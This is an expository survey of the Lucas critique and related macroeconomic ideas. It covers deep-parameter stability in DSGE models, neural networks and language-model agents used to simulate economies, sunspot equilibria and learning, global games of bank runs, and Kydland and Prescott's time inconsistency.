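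Full-scale models of this kind, which economists call DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, can have hundreds of equations that a computer solves together. Many central banks use them to study monetary policy. Schorfheide writes in *Comment* that the key assumption is that the policy under study does not change people's preferences, the available technology or the pattern of random shocks to the economy. Economists call the numbers that describe these things "deep" parameters. In the example, they include the 0.5, which describes how long changes in the real return last.

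### Whether deep parameters stay put

A parameter that economists call deep may still be unstable. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, pointed out that a structural model can break down after a policy change if it misdescribes what people want, what limits their choices or how they form expectations. A backward-looking equation, which predicts inflation or output from past values, may survive the same change, perhaps because the change was small or because people forecast by extrapolating from the past.

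Estrella and Fuhrer tested both kinds of equation on American data from 1966 to 1997. They first checked that policy had changed by fitting an equation for the Federal Reserve's interest rate to data up to September 1979, just before the change of course under Volcker. The equation's typical error rose from 0.77 percentage points in that period to 1.85 afterwards. Only one of their two formal tests found a break at that date, but they treated the break as real because they knew the Federal Reserve had changed its procedures.

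Estrella and Fuhrer then compared backward-looking and forward-looking equations for inflation and for the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. The forward-looking equations came from models of people making the best decisions they could, and included a forecast of the next quarter. By the usual measure of fit, the backward-looking equations explained 81% of the variation in inflation and 90% of the variation in the output gap, while the forward-looking ones explained none. This measure is not quite fair to the forward-looking equations because of how economists have to estimate them, but the difference in fit is very large. Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that some forward-looking models may also be less stable than the backward-looking ones.

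This is good evidence against those equations. It is weaker evidence against structural models in general, since an equation that fits so badly has probably not captured the preferences behind people's decisions. It also doesn't show that the backward-looking equations are safe to rely on. As Estrella and Fuhrer acknowledged, a test can fail to find instability without proving that there is none, and an equation that held up through past policy changes may not hold up through a different one.

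Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, tested a larger DSGE model. They let its parameters drift over time and assumed that the people in the model knew about the drift. They found strong evidence that the parameters had changed, including those that describe how firms set prices. Many DSGE models follow the economist Guillermo Calvo in assuming that in each quarter a fixed share of firms, picked at random, can change their prices. These models treat this share as a deep parameter, but the estimated pricing parameters moved with inflation.

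Such a link makes sense because firms have more reason to change their prices when inflation is high. A price left unchanged for a year loses about 2% of its real value if inflation is 2%, and about 9% if inflation is 10%. If a new policy rule lowers inflation, firms will probably change their prices less often, and the supposedly deep parameter will move. The correlation does not prove that policy caused the drift, since pricing habits could have changed for other reasons. But it is a good reason not to use a model with a fixed share to compare policies that would produce very different inflation rates. Economists can instead model the decision to change a price, with the cost of doing so as the new deep parameter, though they would then have to check whether that cost is stable.

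Swaine, in *Are taste and technology parameters stable?*, also found extensive instability in a simpler structural model of the American economy. By the time Hurtado wrote *DSGE models and the Lucas critique*, researchers had established that design mistakes in a DSGE model can make its parameters shift after a policy change.

Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide showed in 2013 how this can happen even when nobody's preferences change. They simulated an economy under several tax policies, with many different workers who could each take a job or stay at home. They fitted the simulated data with a standard model that treats the population as one typical household. The household's estimated preferences changed with the tax policy, although the workers' preferences stayed the same. The household's apparent willingness to work depends partly on how many workers are close to indifferent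 between working and staying at home, and a new tax changes that number. Tests on real data cannot separate this effect from an actual change in preferences, because nobody knows the true preferences.

The economist David Glasner makes a different objection in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015). Economists who estimate an equilibrium model assume that the economy was in equilibrium when the data were collected. If the economy has since moved further from equilibrium, their forecasts will be wrong even if people's preferences haven't changed. In the interest rate example, an economist who estimated the model while the public was still learning the central bank's rule would wrongly attribute the effects of the public's forecasting errors to lenders or the real return.

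### How much the old equations shift

Economists may not need deep parameters for many purposes if backward-looking equations shift only slightly when policy changes. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, began by noting that several studies had found changes in the Federal Reserve's policy rule over the previous few decades, but others had found that backward-looking models of the economy were fairly stable. These findings appeared to conflict, because if Lucas was right, the models should have shifted along with the rule.

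Rudebusch used an artificial economy where the Lucas critique was true by design. The people in it had rational expectations, and the central bank changed its rule by about as much as researchers thought the Federal Reserve had changed its own. He fitted a popular backward-looking model to the data from this economy and found that its coefficients changed little when the rule changed, even when he varied how much people looked ahead.

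A simpler version of Rudebusch's model economy shows how small the shifts can be. Suppose the central bank used to raise its interest rate by 1.1 points for each extra point of inflation and 0.5 points for each extra point of the output gap, and now raises it by 2.5 points and 1 point, respectively. A backward-looking model includes a coefficient for how much of this quarter's output gap carries over to the next. If people's forecasts have a moderate influence on output, prices and interest rates, Rudebusch's formula implies that this coefficient falls from 0.92 to 0.88. An economist with a few decades of noisy data could easily miss such a change. Rudebusch considered this moderate case within the range of existing estimates. If forecasts have 80% to 90% of the influence, the coefficient falls from 0.65 to 0.37.

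Blinder had found, in evidence from the 1970s and 1980s, that the coefficients of his inflation equation were stable. Rudebusch's experiment suggests that this could have happened even if people were looking ahead and had understood the new policy. The stable coefficients therefore show only that the shifts were too small to detect, not that Lucas was wrong about behaviour. They are also little help in predicting what would happen after a policy change much larger than any in the data.

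Another possible explanation, which Rudebusch traces to Christopher Sims, is that people already expect policymakers to change course from time to time. An apparent change of rule is then something they had allowed for, so they have little reason to change how they forecast.

Jesper Lindé ran a similar experiment in 2001 and found significant shifts. Rudebusch objected that Lindé had used a type of business cycle model that reproduces real economic fluctuations poorly, and policy rules based on the quantity of money, which is hard to interpret for much of the period. He also objected that Lindé had tested very simple equations for consumption and money demand, which no longer interested economists much. He preferred his own approach and a 1989 experiment by John Taylor, which had also found modest effects, because both used models estimated from real data. These are reasonable grounds for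 giving Lindé's result less weight, but it still shows that the size of the problem depends on the economy, the policy and the equation, so we can't assume Rudebusch's result holds for equations he did not test.

### Keeping surprises small

In 2003, Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed that economists using the old equations consider only "modest" interventions, which are too small to make people think the policy rule has changed. People who still expect the old rule should keep behaving as the equations describe.

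Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, explain how this kind of calculation works. The economist keeps every estimated equation, including the one for the central bank's usual behaviour, and adds a surprise in each quarter just large enough to move the interest rate to the level she wants to study. People in the model keep expecting the central bank to follow its usual rule, so they never learn to anticipate the surprises.

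Over two years of surprise rises, real people would at some point reasonably conclude that the central bank had adopted a new rule. Suppose past surprises had a standard deviation, or typical size, of 0.25 points and were unrelated from one quarter to the next. A single rise of 0.25 points would then be ordinary. Four in a row add up to a full point, and chance alone would produce a total that large in only about 2% of four-quarter periods. Eight in a row add up to two points, which would happen by chance in about one in 400 eight-quarter periods.

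Kitagawa and Martinalli ran into this problem when they applied the method to American policy in 2006 and 2007. Using data up to the end of 2005, they looked for the path of interest rates over eight quarters that would best stabilise inflation and the output gap. The path they found had much higher rates than the Federal Reserve set, and following it would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which made the method's main assumption hard to believe. A central bank can still use the method to study a small, brief change, but not to decide whether to adopt a new rule permanently.

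### Building a new rule from past surprises

In 2023, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf developed a way to study lasting policy changes without a full structural model. They assume that people respond to the interest rates they expect, regardless of whether those rates result from a new rule or a temporary departure from the old one. Economists can then use people's responses to past announcements about future interest rates to estimate the effects of a new rule. They combine the measured effects of different surprises so that interest rates follow the path the new rule requires.

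Suppose a rise in oil prices adds 3 points to inflation this year and 2 points next year. Under the old rule, the central bank raises its interest rate by one point for each point of inflation, so the rate goes up by 3 points and then by 2. The economist wants to know what would have happened if the central bank had raised it by two points for each point of inflation. She has measured the effects of two past surprises:

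| Surprise | Interest rate this year | Interest rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate one-point rise | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Announcement of a one-point rise next year | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If she adds both surprises to the oil shock, the interest rate is up by 4 points this year and 3 next year, and inflation is up by 2 points and then 1.5. The increase in the interest rate is twice the increase in inflation in both years, as the new rule requires. She can conclude, without knowing anything about people's preferences, that the new rule would have reduced the rise in inflation from 3 points to 2 this year and from 2 points to 1.5 next year.

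She needed both surprises. If she had measured only the immediate rise, she could have matched the new rule this year by multiplying that rise by 1.5, which gives an interest rate of 4.5 points and inflation of 2.25. But next year the interest rate would still be up by 2 points when the new rule requires 4, and people who knew the rule would expect the higher rate.

The method assumes that people respond the same way to a given path of expected interest rates even when the policy rule changes. This is true in a large class of models, but not all. In Lucas's inflation example, a rule that made inflation steadier would lead producers to respond more strongly to a price rise, even if the rule implied the same expected interest rates this year. The method also assumes that effects add up and grow in proportion, so a four-point rise has exactly four times the effect of a one-point rise. This is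 harder to believe when a policy is much more drastic than the surprises in the data.

Kitagawa and Martinalli show how far current data fall short of what the method needs. They wanted to choose interest rates for eight quarters but had only three separately measured kinds of surprise. With so few, an announcement can set the expected interest rate at only some future dates.

Measurement error is a further problem. Economists usually choose the policy that would be best if their estimates were exactly right. Kitagawa and Martinalli compared this with a Bayesian method, in which economists choose the policy with the lowest expected loss across many plausible values for each estimate. In simulations based on American monetary policy, the Bayesian method did better for at least 95% of the plausible values they tried. The usual method's median shortfall from the best possible policy was almost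 eight times the Bayesian method's for policies that rely on repeated surprises, and three times for announced policies.

For 2006, the Bayesian method recommended raising interest rates and then partly lowering them, whether the central bank relied on repeated surprises or on an announcement. The usual method's recommendation changed shape, and even direction, depending on which of the two the bank used. So a method can avoid the Lucas critique in principle and still give poor advice, because economists have measured too few surprises and measured them too imprecisely.

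### Neural networks trained on economic data

Neural networks can find complicated patterns that economists would not think to put into an equation, but they learn those patterns from data collected under past policies. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested how accurately neural networks predict under a new policy rule. Xu used eight structural models as artificial economies, so the correct answer was always known. Xu trained the networks to predict each economy's next state using data produced under one rule, then tested them on data produced under another.

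In one of the simplest economies, the government raised its average spending by a quarter and made changes in spending last longer. Xu measured the networks' errors relative to the ordinary variation in the data. The errors were at most about 0.08 under the old spending rule, but between 1.2 and 2.9 under the new one, depending on the type of network. In another economy, the government made it cheaper to start a firm, and the number of firms rose by more than 40%. The networks' errors were then between about 13 and 15.

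But in three economies where the new rule kept conditions closer to normal, for example because the central bank responded more strongly to inflation, the errors were only about 0.15 to 0.28. People in those economies also changed their behaviour. This suggests that the largest errors arose mainly because the new policy led to conditions missing from the networks' training data, and less because people behaved differently in familiar conditions.

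Xu then retrained the networks on the same amount of data, this time generated by the structural models under many different rules. The errors fell to between 0.06 and 0.3 in the government spending example and to between 0.1 and 0.7 in the example with new firms. In the three steadier economies the benefit was small, and some of the most flexible networks did slightly worse.

The improvement shows that a network can learn from a structural model how behaviour changes with policy. It doesn't show that a network can infer this without examples from the model because, as Xu acknowledges, the rules in the test fell within the range of the new training data. It also doesn't show that the structural models are right about real economies, because they supplied both the training data and the answers counted as correct. If firms in the real economy change their prices more often when inflation rises,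 but the structural model keeps that frequency fixed, the network will learn the same mistake. Retraining in this way therefore still depends on deep parameters that stay fixed when policy changes.

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, instead modelled household behaviour from data, training neural networks to imitate how American households in a government survey changed their spending and working hours between 2014 and 2018. They kept these networks fixed, placed them in a model of firms, banks and government, and adjusted the rest of the model until it roughly matched the American economy from 2015 to 2019. When they updated the model each year with the latest data, its forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual figures. The model did not predict the fall in output in 2020.

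The approach assumes that households in the same circumstances will keep making the same choices after a change of policy, the assumption Lucas attacked. The networks can respond to a change in income, for example, but cannot account for a new rule that makes the change more likely to last. They would underestimate how much households spend out of a permanent payment, as the estimated equation did in Lucas's spending example.

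The networks also predicted households' behaviour much better than they predicted changes in it. The predicted distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, but each prediction started from the household's actual earlier spending. For changes in behaviour, Mi and colleagues used a scale on which 1 is the error from predicting the same average change for every household. The networks scored 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for working hours, only slightly better than using the average.

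Mi and colleagues asked a language model to choose tax policies that would raise output in a scenario that included a pandemic. When it could first try out policies in the economic model, simulated output in 2025 was 10.29% higher than when it chose taxes directly. The gain came mostly from lower taxes, which led the simulated households to work about 15% more hours in total. The result therefore depended on working hours, the response that the networks predicted worst. Mi and colleagues also used the same economic model to help choose the policies and to measure their success.

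Mi and colleagues also compared their model with an established structural model of government borrowing. Early borrowing raised consumption in both, but it raised output by about 0.1% in the new model and lowered it by about 0.5% in the older one. As they point out, nobody has observed what would have happened, so the comparison cannot show which model is right.

### Language models in place of people

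Given a description of a policy that no household has ever faced, a language model can simulate how a household would respond. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten, Li and colleagues used this ability to study income tax. They created up to 100 simulated workers by giving copies of a language model different ages, occupations and opinions, based on American census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work. Another language model set the tax rates and revised them after the workers had adjusted. In some runs, the workers voted each year on whether to replace the tax-setting model.

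Karten and colleagues say that this voting "mitigates the Lucas critique" because the rules can change along with the economy. But their voting experiments measured the workers' welfare and how often the tax-setter changed, not whether predictions made under one set of rules remained accurate under another. The claim also seems mistaken, since changing the rules more often gives people more occasions to change their behaviour. The workers in the model also reconsider their hours whenever taxes change, which is more relevant to the critique. This would answer it if language models respond to new taxes as real workers would, and the approach assumes that this match will not change.

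Researchers have little evidence for such a match. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that many studies mistake convincing role-play for realistic behaviour. A language model can sound like a shopkeeper who worries about taxes without making a shopkeeper's decisions, because many ways of deciding can produce equally plausible text. Slightly rewording the role can also change the result, and researchers may mistake this for an effect of the policy. Li and Tao add that studies often present a few realistic conversations as evidence without showing how much the results vary between runs.

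Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a tourist district in Nepal where 100 language-model agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. They gave 20 of the agents an unexpected 5,000 rupees. The recipients spent only 3% to 4% of the money, while studies of real households typically find that people spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The comparison is rough, because the agents had only about 13 simulated days to spend it, but the difference is large. An economist who used these agents to study a tax rebate would probably conclude that it does almost nothing for local businesses.

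The agents also hardly ever changed their prices. Regmi and colleagues compared a quiet tourist season with one that had twelve times as many arrivals. Business revenue was 4.6 times as high in the busy season, but the agents changed only about 0.3% of menu prices in either season. This may partly reflect the simulation's setup, since the agents had a tool for changing prices but rarely used it. Replacing the language model with another changed every outcome the researchers measured. Anyone who uses such a simulation to choose a policy therefore needs evidence about which language model behaves most like the people concerned, and has to check again whenever the model is updated.

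Recht (2026), in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, distinguishes two uses of language models as stand-ins for people. A company can train a recommendation system on the models' answers and then test the system on real customers, so it does not matter whether the answers were realistic. Using the answers to learn about people without asking any people is much riskier, because no such test follows. A new tax cannot be tested on real people until it is in force, unless a government first tries it in one region.

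## Several self-consistent outcomes: sunspots and learning in models of expectations

Economists who use structural models predict the effects of a policy by finding a fixed point. Some models have more than one, even if the economist knows everyone's preferences and the available technology exactly. The economist then needs a reason from outside the model to expect one outcome instead of another.

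### Two outcomes for the same bank

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that this can happen to a bank with no bad loans. Suppose 100 people each deposit $100. The bank invests the $10,000 in a project that returns 1.5 times the money after two years, but only the original sum if the bank ends it after one. A quarter of the depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. If people invested on their own, that quarter would get $100 each and the rest $150. The bank instead pays $120 to anyone who withdraws after one year and divides what is left among those who wait. If only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, the bank pays out $3,000, the other $7,000 grows to $10,500, and the remaining 75 depositors get $140 each. People who dislike risk enough will prefer this to investing alone.

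If a share f of the depositors withdraw early, each one who waits gets

$100 × 1.5(1 − 1.2f)/(1 − f)

or nothing, if the money has already run out. This is more than $120 as long as fewer than half withdraw, so a depositor who doesn't need cash and expects a quiet year should wait. If he expects everyone to withdraw, he should join the queue, because the bank can pay only 83 people in full. Calm and a run are both equilibria, and the project is equally good in both.

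A bank that pays everyone who asks until its money runs out cannot offer this kind of insurance without risking a run. Any early payment above $100 makes a run possible, but if the bank paid only $100, depositors would be no better off than if they invested alone. Diamond and Dybvig wrote that anything that led depositors to expect a run would cause one, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a gloomy government forecast "or even sunspots". People would still deposit some of their money if they thought the chance of a run was small enough.

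Economists now use the word "sunspot" for any signal that has no bearing on fundamentals but moves outcomes because people expect it to. Costas Azariadis developed the idea in 1981, as did David Cass and Karl Shell in 1983. Polakow and colleagues see it as a return of the thinking behind the 1954 theorem on public predictions. Suppose the bank's depositors all believe that a run happens whenever astronomers count more than 100 sunspots. In a year with 120 sunspots, each depositor expects the others to withdraw, so they all do. An economist who studied the records would correctly find that sunspots predict bank failures, but the relationship would last only as long as the belief did.

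### Weak interest-rate rules

A model can also have infinitely many self-consistent outcomes. Consider again the central bank that sets its interest rate at φ times inflation, when lenders demand the real return r plus the inflation they expect next year:

φπ = π^e + r

An economist who assumes that inflation depends only on r gets a single answer, A times r, with A = 1/(φ − 0.5). But suppose that inflation also contains an extra amount d that has nothing to do with r. Subtracting the earlier answer from both sides leaves

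φd = d^e

where d^e is the extra inflation that people expect next year.

If φ is 1.5, one extra point of inflation this year is self-consistent only if people expect 1.5 extra points next year, 2.25 the year after, and about 58 in ten years. If people are sure that inflation will never keep growing like this, d must be zero and the earlier answer is the only one. If φ is 0.8, people need only expect 0.8 extra points next year and 0.64 the year after. Because the extra inflation fades, nothing rules it out, and any rumour can raise inflation if everyone expects it to, a situation economists call indeterminacy.

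Under the Taylor principle, named after the economist John Taylor, a central bank should raise its interest rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, which in this example means keeping φ above 1. Evans and McGough (2003) report in *Monetary Policy, Indeterminacy and Learning* that economists have also found indeterminacy under some interest-rate rules in fuller models. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler argued in 2000 that the Federal Reserve had broken the principle before Volcker took over in 1979, so sunspots may have contributed to the instability of the 1970s.

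That is hard to check, because historians would have to identify a signal that moved inflation only because people believed it would. The Taylor principle also relies on people ruling out runaway inflation, which the equation itself does not rule out. Other economists doubt that all the outcomes under a weak rule are real possibilities, because people may have no way to learn them. Ashwin, Beaudry and Ellison (2021) found in *The Unattractiveness of Indeterminate Dynamic Equilibria* that people can learn at least one equilibrium in such situations.

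### Which outcomes people can learn

In practice, people have to work out their forecasts from past data, and an equilibrium is learnable, or expectationally stable, if people who do this converge to it. Suppose a price depends on the price that people expect:

p = μ + αE(p) + noise

Here μ and α are fixed numbers, E(p) is the expected price, and the noise averages zero. The price is measured from some reference level, so it can be negative. Under rational expectations, E(p) = μ + αE(p), and the equilibrium is

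p* = μ/(1 − α)

Now suppose that people don't know μ or α and forecast the average of all past prices. If their forecast is a, the next price will on average be μ + αa, which differs from the forecast by

μ + αa − a = (1 − α)(p* − a)

If α is below 1, this difference has the same sign as p* − a. A forecast that is too low leads to prices above it, a forecast that is too high leads to prices below it, and either way the new data move the average towards p*. If α is above 1, the new data move it away. With μ = 10, the results are:

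| α | Equilibrium | People repeat the last price | People average past prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | Converge | Converge |
| −3 | 2.5 | Diverge | Converge |
| 1.5 | −20 | Diverge | Diverge |

When α is −3, averaging past prices leads people to the self-consistent price of 2.5, but repeating the last price drives them away from it. Without noise, if everyone first expects a price of 3, the price is 10 − 9 = 1. People who repeat the last price then forecast 1, 7, −11 and 43, and their error triples in size each time. People who average past prices forecast 1, then 4 (the average of 1 and 7), then 2, then 2.5. With noise, they would approach 2.5 more gradually.

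Like cautious retraining, averaging works because each new price has less influence on the forecast. Moving the forecast a fraction γ of the way to the latest price multiplies the error by 1 − γ(1 − α), which is 1 − 4γ when α is −3. The error then shrinks if γ is below a half, and when people average, γ has fallen to a third by the third price.

When α is 1.5, adjusting forecasts more cautiously delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it, because each round multiplies the error by 1 + 0.5γ, which is more than 1 for any positive γ. An initial error of 1 grows to about 11 after 100 rounds of averaging, or after six rounds of repeating the last price. When α is 0.5, repeating the last price brings forecasts near 20 faster than averaging does, but they never settle because each one includes the noise from the previous round.

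If the response function is a curve, α is its slope at the fixed point, and the result holds only when people's forecasts start near that point. Economists can use this test to discard some equilibria. *Experimental Macroeconomics* (Duffy, 2006) describes an experiment by Ramon Marimon and Shyam Sunder in an economy with a low-inflation and a high-inflation equilibrium. Given how participants formed their forecasts, only the low-inflation equilibrium was learnable, and it was also the more likely outcome.

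The test doesn't rule out sunspots, however. Michael Woodford showed in 1990 that people can learn to believe in them. Suppose people track the average price separately for periods with "high" and "low" signals. If they initially expect different prices after the two signals, they act differently, the prices differ, and the data seem to confirm that the signal matters. People can learn a sunspot equilibrium that switches between two outcomes if they could learn each outcome separately (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018, *Are Sunspots Learnable?*). But if their expectations after both signals start near the same outcome, they will settle there and ignore the signal.

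### Sunspots in the laboratory

Arifovic and colleagues tested this with 72 people in 12 sessions of six. Each person ran an imaginary firm for 50 rounds. A firm was more productive when the other firms employed more workers. Each participant forecast the other firms' average employment, and a computer then hired the most profitable number of workers for that forecast. The model had equilibria at 6.25, about 12.5 and 16 workers per firm. The slope of the response function is about 7 at the middle equilibrium, so people could learn only the other two. A firm's profit was about 3 points a round at the low equilibrium and 8 at the high one.

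Each round began with an on-screen announcement forecasting high or low employment. The researchers told participants that the announcements were random and that the researchers knew no better than they did what would happen. Employment still came to follow the announcements in nine of the twelve sessions, five of the six where the researchers paid for accurate forecasts and four of the six where they paid for profits. In those last four, participants would have earned more by ignoring the announcements and staying at 16 workers. In the other three sessions, employment seemed to settle at a single level, which was the low one in two sessions and the high one in the third.

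These results may exaggerate the power of sunspots, because the researchers had secretly fixed employment to match the announcements during six practice rounds, so participants began with evidence that the announcements came true. But Arifovic and colleagues describe another experiment, by Dietmar Fehr and others, that had no such practice rounds. Pairs of players chose numbers from 0 to 100 and did better the closer their choices were. They often followed a random number that both could see, though less consistently when each also received a private signal.

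*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. Participants bought and sold goods in a market with two equilibrium prices, each of which suited some traders better than others. In a call market, where everyone submits bids and offers at once, prices followed random public announcements in every session. In a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers arrive, this happened in fewer than half the sessions. Traders who could see what others were doing probably needed the announcements less. The wording also mattered, because an announcement helped only if everyone understood it the same way.

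A random signal can also make people coordinate less well. In *Coordination Problems Triggered by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Siebert and Yang studied groups of three who repeatedly chose between a safe option and one that paid more if everyone picked it. A random forecast pointed to one of the options, and some of the resulting behaviour matched neither equilibrium.

### How quickly people and language models converge

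People may take a long time to reach even a learnable equilibrium. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, describe a 2009 experiment by Peter Heemeijer, Hommes and others. Groups of six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. If m is their average forecast, the price in one kind of market was

p = (20/21)(123 − m) + noise

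as for a crop that farmers plant more of when they expect a high price. In the other kind it was

p = (20/21)(m + 3) + noise

as for a share that traders buy when they expect it to rise. Both markets have an equilibrium of 60, and the slopes are −0.95 and 0.95, so people who average past prices would reach 60 in either. But if their first forecast were 10 too high, they would reduce the error to about 0.2 after two rounds in the crop market, while in the share market it would still be about 8 after 50 rounds.

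Prices in the experiment showed a similar contrast. In the crop market they soon settled close to 60, but in the share market they moved slowly and could drift far from it. Averaging alone would not produce such drifts. Many participants in share markets extrapolated recent trends, which often led to bubbles in related experiments.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues repeated the experiment in spring 2024 with copies of two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the copies could recall their reasoning from at least three earlier rounds and the settings made their answers more varied, prices converged quickly in the crop market and slowly in the share market, as they had with people. The copies still differed less from one another than people did. Among newer models in the asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept prices at or very near the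 asset's fundamental value, while Qwen3-14B produced bubbles about as large as people do.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had fifteen copies of the same language model act as depositors, deciding over twelve rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if they stayed. The depositors could not communicate, and they saw the bank's finances one round late. The researchers ran this five times with each of seven models. The bank failed in 77% of the runs, and with four of the models it failed every time. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to stay unless they gave notice, the failure rate fell to 26%. This worked better than letting the bank pay depositors for a promise to stay.

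The researchers chose the bank's finances so that both outcomes were possible, so the 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail. It is still good evidence that capable models may not find the better equilibrium on their own, even when nobody has spread a rumour or told them to cause trouble. Fu and colleagues also found that coalitions and other agreements worked only if many depositors committed early, before withdrawals began to cause more withdrawals.

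### Whether private information leaves one outcome

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, everyone knows the bank's exact condition and knows that everyone else knows it. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in 1998 that this unrealistic assumption is what makes several outcomes possible. Building on a 1993 paper by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, they showed that there may be only one equilibrium if people have slightly different private information. Economists call these models global games. Morris and Shin wrote about attacks on currencies, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied the argument to bank runs in 2005.

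Suppose a bank has strength s and fails if the share of depositors who run is greater than s. Running costs a depositor 0.4 in lost interest and trouble, and saves him 1 if the bank fails. A bank with s below 0 fails whatever depositors do, and a bank with s of 1 or more always survives. If everyone knows s and it is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one in which nobody runs and the bank survives, and one in which everybody runs and it fails.

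Now suppose each depositor has only his own estimate of s, with a small error. Someone whose estimate is far below 0 will run no matter what he expects the others to do. Someone whose estimate is slightly higher knows that many others probably have estimates low enough to make them run, so he runs too. The same reasoning extends step by step to higher estimates. It also works downwards from depositors whose estimates are so high that they are sure to stay. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single threshold, s*.

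A depositor whose estimate is exactly s* doesn't know how it ranks among the others, so to him the share of depositors with lower estimates, who will run, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bank fails if that share is greater than its strength, which is very close to s*, so the probability of failure is 1 − s*. He is indifferent between running and staying when this equals the cost of 0.4, which gives s* = 0.6. Banks weaker than 0.6 fail, stronger ones survive, and sunspots make no difference.

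In the American record, runs brought down weak banks much more often than strong ones. That pattern is consistent with this result but doesn't confirm it, since weak banks would also fail more often if every bank in the middle range had two possible outcomes.

The argument fails when public information is too good. In a standard version of the model, where errors follow a bell curve, there is sure to be only one equilibrium if

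σ(private) ≤ √(2π) × σ(public)²

where each σ is the typical size of an error. If the bank's published accounts have a typical error of 0.1, each depositor's private estimate must have a typical error of no more than about 0.025, so it must be four times as accurate as the accounts. Few depositors know that much about their bank. A published forecast is public information too, so a forecaster who makes it more accurate may bring back the second outcome. As *Sunspots in Global Games* notes, public announcements can prevent a bank run by coordinating people's expectations, but they can also start one.

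George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan found two more ways in which several outcomes can become possible again. A government that acts to deter an attack may reveal information about its strength. And if people can attack repeatedly, everyone learns something when a bank or currency survives the first attack.

There is also a practical objection, made in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), that it is hard to describe depositors' information in a way that stays accurate from one bank or crisis to the next, and that small mistakes can change the predicted outcome. When customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023, many had been reading the same posts on social media. An economist who treated their information as mostly private could have predicted a single outcome with unjustified confidence.

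### Proofs about models with several outcomes

A result proved for one equilibrium may be false in another. In the example with 100 depositors, the calm equilibrium leaves $7,000 invested for the second year, so someone who considered only that equilibrium could wrongly conclude that at least $5,000 always stays invested, when in a run nothing does. A valid proof must either cover every outcome the model allows or show that the outcomes it leaves out cannot happen.

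The proof can cover every outcome by treating the choice between equilibria as nondeterministic, meaning open and with no probabilities attached. If it assumed a 1% chance of a run instead, the result would depend on a number that a single rumour could change. The proof should also cover behaviour that matches no equilibrium, because participants in the experiments often took several rounds to coordinate, and some groups never did.

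Ruling out outcomes because people could not learn them, or because people have different information, requires further assumptions about how people learn or what they know. When α is −3, for example, the price settles at 2.5 if people forecast it by averaging past prices, but not if they expect the last price to repeat.

It is safer to change the institution so that the bad outcome is no longer self-consistent. Diamond and Dybvig considered a bank that stops withdrawals after a set number. If the bank in the example stops after 40, it has paid out $4,800, and the remaining $5,200 grows to $7,800, or $130 for each of the other 60 depositors. Anyone who doesn't need cash early then does better to wait than to take $120, whatever he expects the others to do. At least $5,200 stays invested even if the depositors behave irrationally, so the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about their expectations.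 But if 50 people need their money after one year, ten of them will have to go without, even though the proof still holds.

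## Time inconsistency: why an optimal plan is abandoned once people have acted on it

A bank that promises to stop withdrawals after the fortieth customer prevents a run only if depositors believe it. Suppose that one year 50 people need their money early. After paying 40 of them, the managers could also pay the other ten and still have enough left to give $120 to everyone who waits. That seems kinder than turning the ten away. But if depositors foresee that the bank will relent whenever the queue is long, the promise gives them no reason to wait, and a run is possible again.

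This is an example of time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when announced is no longer best once people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even governments that understand the economy perfectly face the same problem with floods, patents and inflation.

### Steering machines and steering people

Engineers use optimal control theory to steer machines. At each moment, the controller picks the best action for the current situation, assuming it will choose later actions the same way. This works for a rocket because its current position depends on how its engines have already fired, not on what the controller will do later. But people's decisions today depend on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Kydland and Prescott therefore called economic planning "a game against rational economic agents" rather than against nature.

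Kydland and Prescott's first example was a flood plain. Suppose some families would gain $10 million by living there, floods would do $50 million of damage to their houses, and levees to prevent this would cost taxpayers $30 million. The best plan is to build no levees. Families who believed the government would stick to that plan would stay away, since they would lose $50 million to gain $10 million. But once the houses are there, spending $30 million on levees is better than allowing $50 million of damage. The families foresee this and build, and society is $20 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. A law against building there would avoid the loss.

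Once a company has developed and patented a drug, patients would benefit if anyone could make it, so a government that looked only at the current situation would cancel the patent. Companies that expected this would not develop the next drug. Kydland and Prescott noted that hardly anyone took canceling patents seriously. Economists instead compared policy rules by asking how long patents should last. Yet in the 1970s some people proposed taxing away the "excessive" profits of oil companies, arguing correctly that a tax could not affect investments already made. Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were already holding back from developing new sources of oil because they expected price controls.

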